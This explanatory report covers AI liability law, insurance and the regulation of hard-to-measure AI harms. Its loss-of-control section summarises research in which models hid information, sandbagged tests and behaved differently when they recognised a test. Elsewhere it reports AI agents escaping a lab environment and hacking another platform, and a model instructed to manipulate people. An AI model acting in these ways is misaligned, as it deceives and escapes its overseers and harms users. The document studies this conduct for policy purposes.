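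Claimants can improve their odds with evidence about their own case. A chatbot's logs record what it told the person and when, while most people injured by a chemical have no such detailed record of their exposure. Claimants can also try to rule out other causes. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents families suing OpenAI, describes Mathias Habib as a healthy 15-year-old with no history of mental health problems, who died by suicide after three months of conversations with ChatGPT. It says a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. This is the claimants' account, and investigators can't find a cause for some suicides, but a court could reasonably give such a case much better odds than the average.

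### Shares, presumptions and disclosure

One remedy is proportional liability, under which the company pays each claimant a share of the loss equal to the probability that its product caused it. If each of the 140 injuries costs $1 million, the company pays about 29 percent of each, or $40 million in total, which equals the cost of the 40 injuries its product caused. But 100 people receive money for injuries the product did not cause, while the 40 people it did injure receive less than a third of their losses.

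Britain's nuclear industry has run a voluntary scheme like this since the 1980s for workers who develop cancer. Experts use a worker's recorded radiation dose to estimate the probability that radiation caused the cancer. The scheme pays the full amount at 50 percent or more and a quarter of it at 20 to 30 percent. An ordinary court would award nothing to a worker with a 29 percent probability. The scheme works because employers measured each worker's dose and decades of research link dose to cancer, but nobody has an equivalent dose scale for conversations with a chatbot.

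Other remedies help claimants when the company holds the evidence they need. A court can order the company to disclose it, or can presume a fact and leave the company to disprove it. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive, allows both. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI, as a product.

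Claimants must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link, as Mondaq explains. But once a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. The court also presumes causation if the product was defective and the injury is the kind the defect typically causes. If the technology is so complex that proving a defect or causal link is excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court must presume either one if the claimant has shown it to be likely. The company may try to rebut any of these presumptions.

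These rules would help a family that could not otherwise see the developer's safety tests. They are less useful if those tests show that the product raised the risk of injury by 40 percent, because the probability that it caused a given injury is then 29 percent, which is too low to make a causal link likely. The family could instead argue that the injury was typical of the defect, but the company could reply that 71 percent of such injuries would have happened anyway. The directive does not provide for the company to pay a share of the damages.

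The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data, but not purely financial losses. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is therefore liable if the agent injures someone but not if it loses their money. *Agents IA* adds that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses caused by its own agent.

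Each EU country must write the directive into national law. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported that five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament. One private party normally cannot sue another on the basis of a directive alone. Austrian courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive where they can, but claimants may not get all of its benefits until parliament acts.

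A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, covered fault-based claims. If a company had breached a duty of care, courts would in some cases have presumed that the breach led to what the AI system did. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for its return, while a leading centre-right member argued that the AI Act was enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

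The debate returned because hundreds of AI agents escaped from a protected environment at OpenAI in July 2026 and hacked another company's platform. The agents had not yet been sold, so the revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market or put into service, may not apply. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, wants a liability law that includes testing and development. Stanciuc adds that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has floated a similar idea for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

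### Chatbot cases in American courts

The first major American case concerned Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who died by suicide in 2024 after long conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the claims to proceed. According to the law firm Winston & Strawn, the judge treated the app as a product, but only for alleged defects in its design, not in the ideas or expressions within it. The judge was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the Constitution.

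In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle Garcia's case and several others, before a jury had decided whether the chatbot caused the death. Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the court filings, and the companies did not disclose the terms. The judge dismissed Garcia's case but gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

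The largest group of cases is now in San Francisco, where a court agreed in February 2026 to coordinate twelve lawsuits against OpenAI. The claimants say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information on how to harm themselves. National Law Review notes that OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software-based service" in its filings, which matters because strict liability generally applies to products. In October, lawyers filed four more suits that they expected to join the group.

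In a separate federal case, a family alleges that ChatGPT contributed to the suicide of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who had killed his mother. In April 2026 the judge refused OpenAI's request to make the case wait for a related one in state court (Daily Journal, 2026). Google is trying to end a case over a man who killed himself after using its Gemini chatbot. It argues that product liability is not suited to a chatbot's changing outputs (Mealey's, *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says*, 2026).

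In cases about violence against others, the causal chain also includes the attacker's decision. A woman has sued OpenAI over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replies that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

These rulings decided whether cases could go ahead without deciding whether a chatbot had caused an injury. The nearest verdict concerns social media. Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports that a Los Angeles judge upheld a $6 million award to a young woman who said she had become addicted to the companies' platforms as a child. American juries can therefore accept that a digital product harmed someone's mental health, but each chatbot case will depend on its own evidence.

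Governments can avoid much of the causation problem by suing over a company's safety claims instead of the harm itself. On 14 October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly for making unfounded claims that its products were safe (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). To win, a state generally has to prove that the company misled consumers, but not that ChatGPT caused a particular death. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed for four advocacy groups against five AI companies over escaped agents, seeks a court order instead of damages, so the court would not need to put a price on the harm.

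When an AI agent causes harm, a court may also have to decide who is responsible. In August 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that when a person uses an AI agent to access a computer, American hacking law treats the person, not the agent, as the one accessing it. Techdirt points out that it is difficult to decide which person that is. It could be the user who set the task, the business that supplied the agent or the developer of the model.

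### Where liability works worse than regulation

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell asked when the threat of a lawsuit makes companies careful enough. He found four conditions that favour regulation over liability:

- The regulator knows more about the risk than the company does.
- The company could not pay for all the harm it might cause.
- The company might escape a lawsuit, for example because the harm is spread thinly, appears years later or is hard to trace.
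- Lawsuits cost more to run than rules do.

The best argument for holding AI developers liable is that they usually know more about their models than governments do. Courts also spend money only after someone has been harmed, whereas inspectors have to check safe companies as well as dangerous ones. But developers may often escape lawsuits, and a catastrophe could cost more than any of them could pay.

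An invented example shows why a company's assets matter. A developer worth $100 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. A precaution that costs $200 million a year would halve that chance.

| | Society | The developer |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the disaster happens | $1 trillion | $100 billion, all it has |
| Expected yearly saving from the precaution | $500 million | $50 million |
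| Saving minus cost | +$300 million | −$150 million |

The precaution is clearly worth taking, but a developer that cared only about money would not take it, because it cannot lose more than it owns. This would be true even if the court established causation perfectly and awarded the full trillion. The developer might still take the precaution for other reasons, including that its staff could die in the disaster too.

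Shavell concluded that governments should often use both regulation and liability. A rule can require the precautions that regulators know about, and liability gives companies a reason to take precautions that only the companies know about. The revised Product Liability Directive connects the two by having courts presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of injury the claimant suffered.

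### Charging for disasters that have not happened

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil proposes a way to use liability to deter disasters that no company could pay for, which he calls uninsurable risks. Nobody could collect damages after human extinction, for example, so the threat of a lawsuit can't deter companies from risking it. Weil would have courts award damages for such risks when an AI system causes a smaller injury in a way that suggests it could have caused a catastrophe.

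Suppose an AI agent deceives its operator and steals $1 million to pay for a task. The court orders the developer to repay the money, and adds punitive damages that reflect the chance that similar behaviour could have led to a disaster. In simplified form,

*punitive damages per case = P × H / N*

Here *P* is the probability of the catastrophe that the developer risked, *H* is the value of the harm and *N* is the number of smaller cases expected from the same conduct. Weil would concentrate the damages on cases where the precautions needed to prevent the small harm would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe. Harm caused by a deceitful AI agent would qualify, but a robotaxi collision probably would not.

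If courts value each of 8 billion lives at $10 million, extinction would be a loss of $80 quadrillion. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction is then an expected loss of $80 billion. If 20 smaller cases are likely, dividing that amount equally among them means the developer owes $4 billion in each.

An obvious objection is that courts would have to estimate *P*, which nobody can measure. If one expert puts *P* at 1 in 10 million and another at 1 in 100,000, the award in the same case would be $400 million by the first estimate and $40 billion by the second. No record of past extinctions could show which expert was right, and *N* is also a guess.

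Weil accepts that these estimates are difficult, but regulators also have to judge the size of a risk before deciding which precautions are worth the cost. Awarding only ordinary damages implicitly prices the uninsurable risk at zero, which is surely too low. This is a good reply to the view that liability should ignore the risk. It is less convincing as a defence of a particular award, because a court using Weil's formula needs a number for *P*, whereas a regulator can require a sensible precaution without one.

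The proposal also depends on a warning case, because if the first serious failure is the catastrophe itself, no court will have had a chance to award damages for the risk beforehand. American constitutional law may be another obstacle, since the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful. A punitive award of $4 billion on top of $1 million in compensation would be 4,000 times the compensation.

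Weil would also hold developers strictly liable for harm from especially dangerous systems and require them to carry insurance that increased with the danger. If insurers were willing to sell it, this insurance would ensure that more money was available after a disaster. It would also give insurers a reason to examine developers closely, rather like the licensed private regulators that Hadfield and Clark propose.

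### How insurers price a risk

Insurers start from how often claims occur and how large they are:

*premium = frequency × severity + expenses + a charge for uncertainty*

Suppose an insurer has 10,000 business customers that use AI, and each has a 1 percent chance a year of a $1 million claim. The expected cost is $10,000 per customer, or $100 million in total. If the claims are independent, the total has a standard deviation of about $10 million, so it will almost always be between $70 million and $130 million, and the insurer needs only a modest reserve.

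The reserve has to be much larger if customers' claims tend to come together. For *n* similar customers,

*standard deviation of the total = s × √(n × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))*

where *s* is the standard deviation for one customer, and *ρ* is the correlation between any two customers' claims, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always happen together. A correlation of just 0.01 raises the standard deviation from $10 million to $100 million. With a correlation of 1, the insurer would pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. The average cost is $100 million a year in every case.

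AI insurers lack good figures for the frequency, cost and correlation of claims. Incident counts do not give a frequency, because nobody knows how much the systems are used. Secret settlements, such as the one in Garcia's case, hide how much claims cost. Correlation may be the worst problem, since thousands of businesses can depend on the same model. Tomei and colleagues warn that such shared components could spread failures across whole industries, and that opaque models and unsettled liability law make the risk harder to assess.

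Where insurers understand a risk, their prices can make customers safer. Tomei and colleagues describe owners of commercial buildings who responded to rising premiums by fitting new roofs and making other improvements. Insurers know roughly how much a better roof reduces storm damage. They have no comparable figures for most AI safeguards, so they cannot work out what discount to offer for them.

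### What policies cover and exclude

Many older business policies do not mention AI, so an insurer could have to pay AI claims it never meant to cover. Insurers have responded with explicit exclusions, and a few also sell policies specifically for AI. The forms numbered CG come from Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers. They have been available since January 2026, and each insurer decides whether to use them.

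| Policy or form | What it does |
|---|---|
| Verisk's CG 40 47 | Removes injury, property damage, and harms such as defamation from general liability cover if they arise from generative AI |
| Verisk's CG 40 48 | Removes only harms such as defamation and some advertising claims |
| Verisk's CG 35 08 | Removes injury and property damage linked to generative AI from separate product liability policies |
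| W. R. Berkley's PC 51380 | Excludes almost any claim connected with AI from policies for directors and professionals |
| Munich Re's aiSure | Pays if an AI system performs worse than an agreed standard |
| Armilla's policy, sold through Lloyd's of London | Covers legal claims against a business whose AI system underperforms |

The exclusions are broad. If a shop's chatbot told a customer to mix two cleaning products and the fumes injured the customer, CG 40 47 could leave the shop without general liability cover, even though the shop would probably be covered if an employee had given the same advice.

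The specialist policies cover failures that insurers can test for. An insurer can check a model's accuracy on a company's own documents before setting a price, then check again after a claim, so both sides can see if it has fallen, say from 95 percent to 85. Such a policy is useful to a company that buys AI to read invoices, but it does not cover the risk that a model will help someone make a weapon.

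AI developers have limited insurance. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks, although one of its sources thought the true figure was much lower. That year, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case. Tomei and colleagues note that some AI suppliers promise customers unlimited compensation to keep sales up, but customers can recover only as much as the supplier is able to pay.

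Insurers could pass part of the largest risks to investors through catastrophe bonds. Investors earn interest but lose their money if a defined event occurs, such as a hurricane above a certain wind speed. An AI bond would need a trigger that everyone could measure, such as the number of hours a major model was unavailable. Tomei and colleagues point out that such triggers may not match real losses, as with the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed millions of computers in 2024. A model that stayed online while giving thousands of companies bad advice would not trigger a bond based on outages.

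Even a thriving insurance market would reveal little about catastrophic risk. An insurer that sells $10 million of cover pays $10 million whether the damage is $20 million or $1 trillion, so its premium depends on the likelihood of damage up to that limit. Governments that used premiums to measure AI risk would learn mostly about common, moderate losses.

### The nuclear precedent

American nuclear power had a similar problem in the 1950s. A 1957 government study put the property damage from a worst-case reactor accident at up to $7 billion, but private insurers would cover only $60 million per plant. That year Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million of government cover and capped total liability at $560 million, less than a tenth of the study's figure.

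The industry later replaced the government cover with a pool. Each plant now buys $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owner of every large reactor in the country must pay up to about $158 million per reactor. With about 95 reactors, the pool could provide roughly $15 billion. Operators are not liable beyond these amounts, and Congress would have to decide how to pay for the rest. After a serious release of radiation, operators give up several legal defences, so victims would have to prove causation but not negligence.

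The pool gives each owner a reason to care about safety at other companies' plants. In 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident, the industry set up a body through which operators inspect one another's plants. Fear of stricter regulation and public opposition also contributed to that decision.

The cap subsidizes owners, because they do not pay the full cost of the worst accidents. Dubin and Rothwell (1990) valued this subsidy at about $22 million per reactor per year, while the Congressional Budget Office (2008) put it at about $600,000. The gap between these estimates shows how hard it is to price rare disasters, even for a technology with decades of engineering studies and operating records. Losses can also exceed the American pool several times over, as in Japan, where compensation for the 2011 Fukushima disaster has passed ¥10 trillion.

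A similar law for AI could require developers to buy as much insurance as the market would sell and share losses above that. It would provide money for victims without requiring a precise estimate of the chance of a catastrophe. But six developers that each promised $5 billion would raise only $30 billion, and they would have to show their most valuable secrets to rivals or a common inspector. A cap on liability would also weaken the deterrent that Weil wants to strengthen. Congress accepted a weaker deterrent in 1957 because it wanted companies to build reactors, but AI companies are already building models without a cap.

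## Harms that have no agreed measure

A reactor accident has a date, a place and an owner, so Congress could at least decide who should pay for one. Some harms people fear from AI are much less distinct. Chatbots may manipulate their users or make them emotionally dependent. Developers may lose control of their systems. People may gradually lose influence over companies, governments and armies as AI takes over more of the decisions. Since 2025, researchers have tried to measure all of these harms and have met a different obstacle each time.

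### The line between influence and harm

Researchers can test a chatbot's influence as they would test a drug, by giving it to some people and not others. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) reports such a test, done at Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave their view on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some then read cards that favoured one side, while the others discussed the subject with Gemini 3 Pro, which had hidden instructions to persuade them. In about half of these conversations, the model was also instructed to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Afterwards, participants could back their opinion with money, for example by giving up part of their bonus to support a campaign.

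In the policy conversations, 30.3 percent of the model's responses contained a manipulative technique when the instructions asked for one, compared with 8.8 percent when they did not. Both versions were more persuasive than the cards, but neither was significantly more persuasive than the other. A regulator would therefore judge the first version much worse by counting techniques, but not by counting changed minds. Neither count measures harm, because a person who changes their mind may be better off. The results also varied by country and subject. The model was most persuasive about investments and least about supplements, so a test on one subject is a poor guide to another.

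Emotional dependence takes longer to develop. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal workings to create five versions, from cold and formal to very eager for friendship. The table compares the friendlier versions with the colder ones, in points on scales from 0 to 100.

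| Outcome | Friendlier versions compared with colder ones |
|---|---|
| How engaging users found the first conversation | 11 points higher |
| How engaging they found the twentieth | 4 points higher |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6 points higher |
| Wish to seek AI companionship in future | 6 points higher |
| Emotional and social health after four weeks | No detectable difference |

Over the month, about 23 percent of participants grew sadder at parting from the chatbot while enjoying the conversations less. Kirk and colleagues treat this as a sign of developing dependence, because people with addictions often keep wanting something they like less and less. For every 23 people who used a friendlier version instead of a colder one, one more showed the pattern. That implies roughly 25 percent of people with a friendlier chatbot and 21 percent of those with a cold, formal one. Much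 of the extra sadness came in the last week, when everyone was about to lose access, so the measure may pick up something more ordinary than dependence.

Other evidence is no clearer. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial with 183 people in which a companion chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness and was less habit-forming than word games. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review which concluded that the 12 studies it covered had not shown true attachment or addiction. Psychologists usually use the word "addiction" only when people have lost control of a habit or continue it despite real damage to their lives.

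Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned AI that manipulates people or exploits their vulnerabilities, but only if it causes "significant harm" or is reasonably likely to. The European Commission's guidelines give the example of a therapy chatbot that exploits people with mental disabilities, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI therapy under the EU AI Act*. Akbulut and colleagues kept the stakes in their experiments low because researchers cannot ethically inflict real harm on participants. The strongest evidence would therefore have to come from people who have already been harmed, and someone would then have to show that the chatbot caused the harm.

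The Commission has reviewed the Act's list of banned practices and found no need for changes yet. Smith (2026) links therapy chatbots to documented deaths in Europe and notes that the Commission concluded it should monitor them and collect more evidence. BEUC's *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026) calls for the Act to recognise dependency and emotional manipulation as psychological damage even where nobody suffers physical harm. Regulators would then have more cases to consider, but they would still have to decide how much dependence counts as damage.

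### Loss of control without a track record

Developers lose control of an AI system if it acts against their wishes and they cannot stop it. Researchers look for early signs by putting models in situations designed to elicit misbehaviour. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI measured how often models took covert actions, such as hiding information or deliberately doing badly on a test. Across 26 evaluations, OpenAI's o3 took covert actions 13 percent of the time. After training designed to prevent this behaviour, the rate fell to 0.4 percent.

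The researchers also found that models were less likely to act covertly when they recognised a test, so the training may have reduced covert behaviour by less than the measured amount. Models have become more likely to recognise tests since then.

Even an exact rate of misbehaviour would not be enough to calculate the risk of a catastrophe. Weather forecasters can check whether it rains on about 30 percent of the days to which they gave a 30 percent chance of rain. Nobody can check forecasts of AI catastrophes this way, because no such catastrophe has happened. Suppose AI agents do 100 million tasks a year and act covertly in 0.4 percent of them, or 400,000 times. If one covert action in a million leads to a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is about 33 percent. If one in a billion does, the chance is 0.04 percent, and the test results fit both assumptions equally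 well.

Near misses help only a little in estimating the risk of catastrophe. Agents escaped at OpenAI in July 2026, so we know that escapes happen, but we can infer very little from one escape that didn't end in catastrophe about how often others would.

California's SB 53 requires a developer to report a model's deception only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If a model conceals a failed safety check, the developer has to judge how much this raises a risk that nobody has measured. If the developer decides that the increase is too small to matter, the state has no measurement it could use to dispute that decision.

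### A decline with no unit and nobody to blame

People could lose influence over society even if every AI system did what its owner wanted. A hospital, a bank and a ministry might each reasonably hand decisions to AI because it was faster or more accurate. Together, these choices could leave people with little say over how society works and without the skills to take the decisions back. Researchers call this gradual disempowerment.

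Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for something similar in individual users. They had AI models rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, from one week in December 2025, for signs that the conversation could distort the user's beliefs or that the user handed over moral judgements or personal decisions. About one conversation in 1,300 (0.076 percent) had severe potential to distort beliefs, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of these problems, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software.

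The ratings are fairly rough. More than 95 percent were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale had only four levels: none, mild, moderate and severe. A rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe". Several of the researchers also worked at Anthropic. The study covers single conversations, not institutions. For example, a ministry could let AI draft all its regulations without any conversation distorting an official's beliefs.

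*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), published by the research organisation RAND, proposes measures for institutions. Its model starts from decisive coalitions, the groups large enough to settle a decision. The measures would track how large the smallest such coalitions are, who belongs to them and how decisive power is spread.

Suppose five people on a bank's lending committee decide by majority, so any three of them can approve a loan. The bank then adds four AI systems with one vote each. Approval now takes five votes out of nine, so the four systems need only one person to vote with them. If a fifth system replaces one of the people, the systems can approve loans by themselves. People can also lose influence while keeping all the votes. If an AI system picks 20 of 200 applications for the committee to consider, it rejects the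 other 180 without a committee vote.

This works well for a committee with written voting rules, but power is less formal in most organisations. If an official follows an AI system's advice 99 times out of 100, the count doesn't show whether the advice is excellent or the official has stopped thinking about it. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* makes this objection to measures of AI adoption in general, since a programmer who lets AI write all their code hasn't necessarily lost any power that matters. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a scale of human agency from 0 to 1 but leaves open how influence is divided among people, so a society in which a thousand people controlled everything through AI might score the same as a democracy.

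*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that armed forces might not detect the decline in human influence until they had already given up human authority. It calls for a formal definition of gradual disempowerment and for research into the point at which the loss becomes critical.

Even a good unit would not settle who is responsible. If 500 hospitals each automate a few decisions, and after ten years no doctor can do the work unaided, no single hospital caused the loss. Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand, override and stop them. Once the rule takes effect in 2027 and 2028, an inspector can check each system for this. But every system in the 500 hospitals could comply while human influence across the health service declined, because nobody has to assess their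 combined effect.

### Bans on recognisable cases

Some rules let governments act against these harms without first measuring them. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI apps that make sexualised fake images of real people without their consent. An official who sees an app produce such an image can act without estimating how many victims there are or how much they suffered. Malwarebytes' *The AI Act kicks into action* (2026) points out that authorities can pursue both the companies that provide these systems and those that deploy them.

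The ban is workable because the images are easy to recognise and almost nobody defends the apps. But the AI Act does not regulate people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so the ban doesn't cover someone who runs a downloaded model at home, though other laws may punish them for sharing the images. Nobody will know whether the ban has made the images rarer unless someone counts them. States accepted similar uncertainty when they banned biological weapons without a way to verify compliance.

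Lawmakers are trying to treat manipulation the same way, by banning particular features instead of their effects. In *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, Levy (2026) reports that a New York law taking effect on 1 January 2027 prohibits a dozen features when a companion chatbot talks to a child. The state has to prove what the chatbot told the child, but not how the conversation affected the child's mind.

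In November 2026, the European Commission proposed a broader version, the Digital Fairness Act, which would prohibit online interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, explain that it would also ban specific designs in all circumstances, through a list the Commission could extend. The general rule again requires a definition of manipulation, a problem the list largely avoids. One candidate for the list is the guilt appeal that some companion apps make when a user tries to leave. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites an audit that found manipulative farewells in five of six companion apps.

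A list of features to ban cannot cover harm that comes from ordinary use. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Those who stopped for two weeks became less lonely and spent more time with other people, partly because they asked people for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. Most had used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. Participants knew which group they were in, which may have affected their answers about loneliness. If the result is right, a useful product made people lonelier while working as intended.

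### Evidence of steps taken

A process duty requires a company to take certain steps, whatever the outcome. Under the White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments signed in September 2026, six large AI companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Reuters (December 2026) also reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies must therefore choose their auditors a month before the standards are due.

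An auditor can confirm that a company has a safety team, that the team tested a model and that senior managers read its objections. This is useful evidence of the company's diligence, but it doesn't measure the risk, because the tests could still have missed a dangerous ability. The accord also doesn't cover developers that didn't sign it, and signatories can withdraw.

Some states require chatbot companies to follow certain procedures. Levy reports that under a California law signed in September, chatbot developers must examine how a model could endanger children, document what they did to remove those dangers and have an outside auditor check their work. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) found in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* that laws in twelve states share requirements such as telling users that they are talking to AI and having a plan for users in crisis. Officials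 can check whether companies meet these two requirements without deciding whether chatbots make people unhappy.

Process duties may also be the most practical response to gradual disempowerment. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making. A hospital could switch off its triage system for one day a year to test whether staff can still do the work. This would not stop the hospital from handing over more decisions afterwards.

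### Putting the burden on the developer

A company can usually sell a product until a regulator shows that it is dangerous. Where a safety case is required, the company may not go ahead until the regulator accepts a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain introduced this requirement for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988. If nobody can measure a risk, the uncertainty counts against the developer, much as missing data count against an American power plant.

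An AI developer could argue that its model cannot cause a catastrophe, or that safeguards would stop the model if it tried. Tests can support the first argument for a weak model, but as capabilities improve, fewer leading models will be weak enough. The second argument requires evidence about how a model behaves when it is trying to get past the safeguards and hasn't detected a test.

The regulator also has to decide how much evidence is enough. If it demanded proof that the chance of losing control was below one in a million a year, no developer could provide it, and the rule would amount to a ban. If it accepted any careful argument, approval would mean little. A British Nimrod military aircraft had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared the case had assumed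 the aircraft was safe anyway and had missed the design flaws behind the fire.

A safety case also covers only one system in one setting. Each of the 500 hospitals could make a sound safety case for its own software, and none of those cases would show the decline in human influence.

Governments can, and sometimes should, act on a harm that nobody has measured. But without a measurement, they cannot tell how much of the harm remains afterwards or whether a stricter rule would be worth its cost.

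### How a measure can make things worse

Gasser and colleagues warn of the opposite danger, that measuring something changes it. They imagine an operator who judges an AI platform by user engagement. The AI learns to promote whatever keeps people scrolling, including divisive political content, so engagement rises while the platform gets worse.

The Google DeepMind experiments suggest how this could happen with manipulation. Appeals to fear and guilt were among the model's most common manipulative techniques, but participants who encountered them were less likely to change their minds. If a law capped the share of responses that contained manipulative techniques, a developer could comply by removing these appeals. The model would then look safer but might become more persuasive. The correlation does not prove this, since the model may have used fear and guilt mostly on people who were already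 resisting. But that possibility is a good reason not to write this measure into law yet.

User ratings may be misleading too. Sharma and colleagues found that people gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that could distort their beliefs or take decisions away from them. Developers use ratings like these to train models, which can reinforce behaviour that a regulator would want to reduce.

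Gasser and colleagues also want researchers to examine how measurement determines what can be governed. For example, the EU has a precise rule about models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP but no rule about how many of a ministry's decisions people should still make, though the second may matter more. Bans have a similar bias, because lawmakers notice harms with identifiable victims and visible evidence, such as fake nude images, more readily than a slow loss of influence, which has neither.

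They propose using several measures that limit one another, without combining them into a single score. For a ministry, these could include how many of the AI system's decisions officials overrule, interviews with staff who tried to overrule it, and exercises with the system switched off. Officials could raise the first number by rejecting a few unimportant recommendations, but that would not help them run the ministry without AI for a day. Somebody would still have to decide what to do when the measures gave conflicting results.
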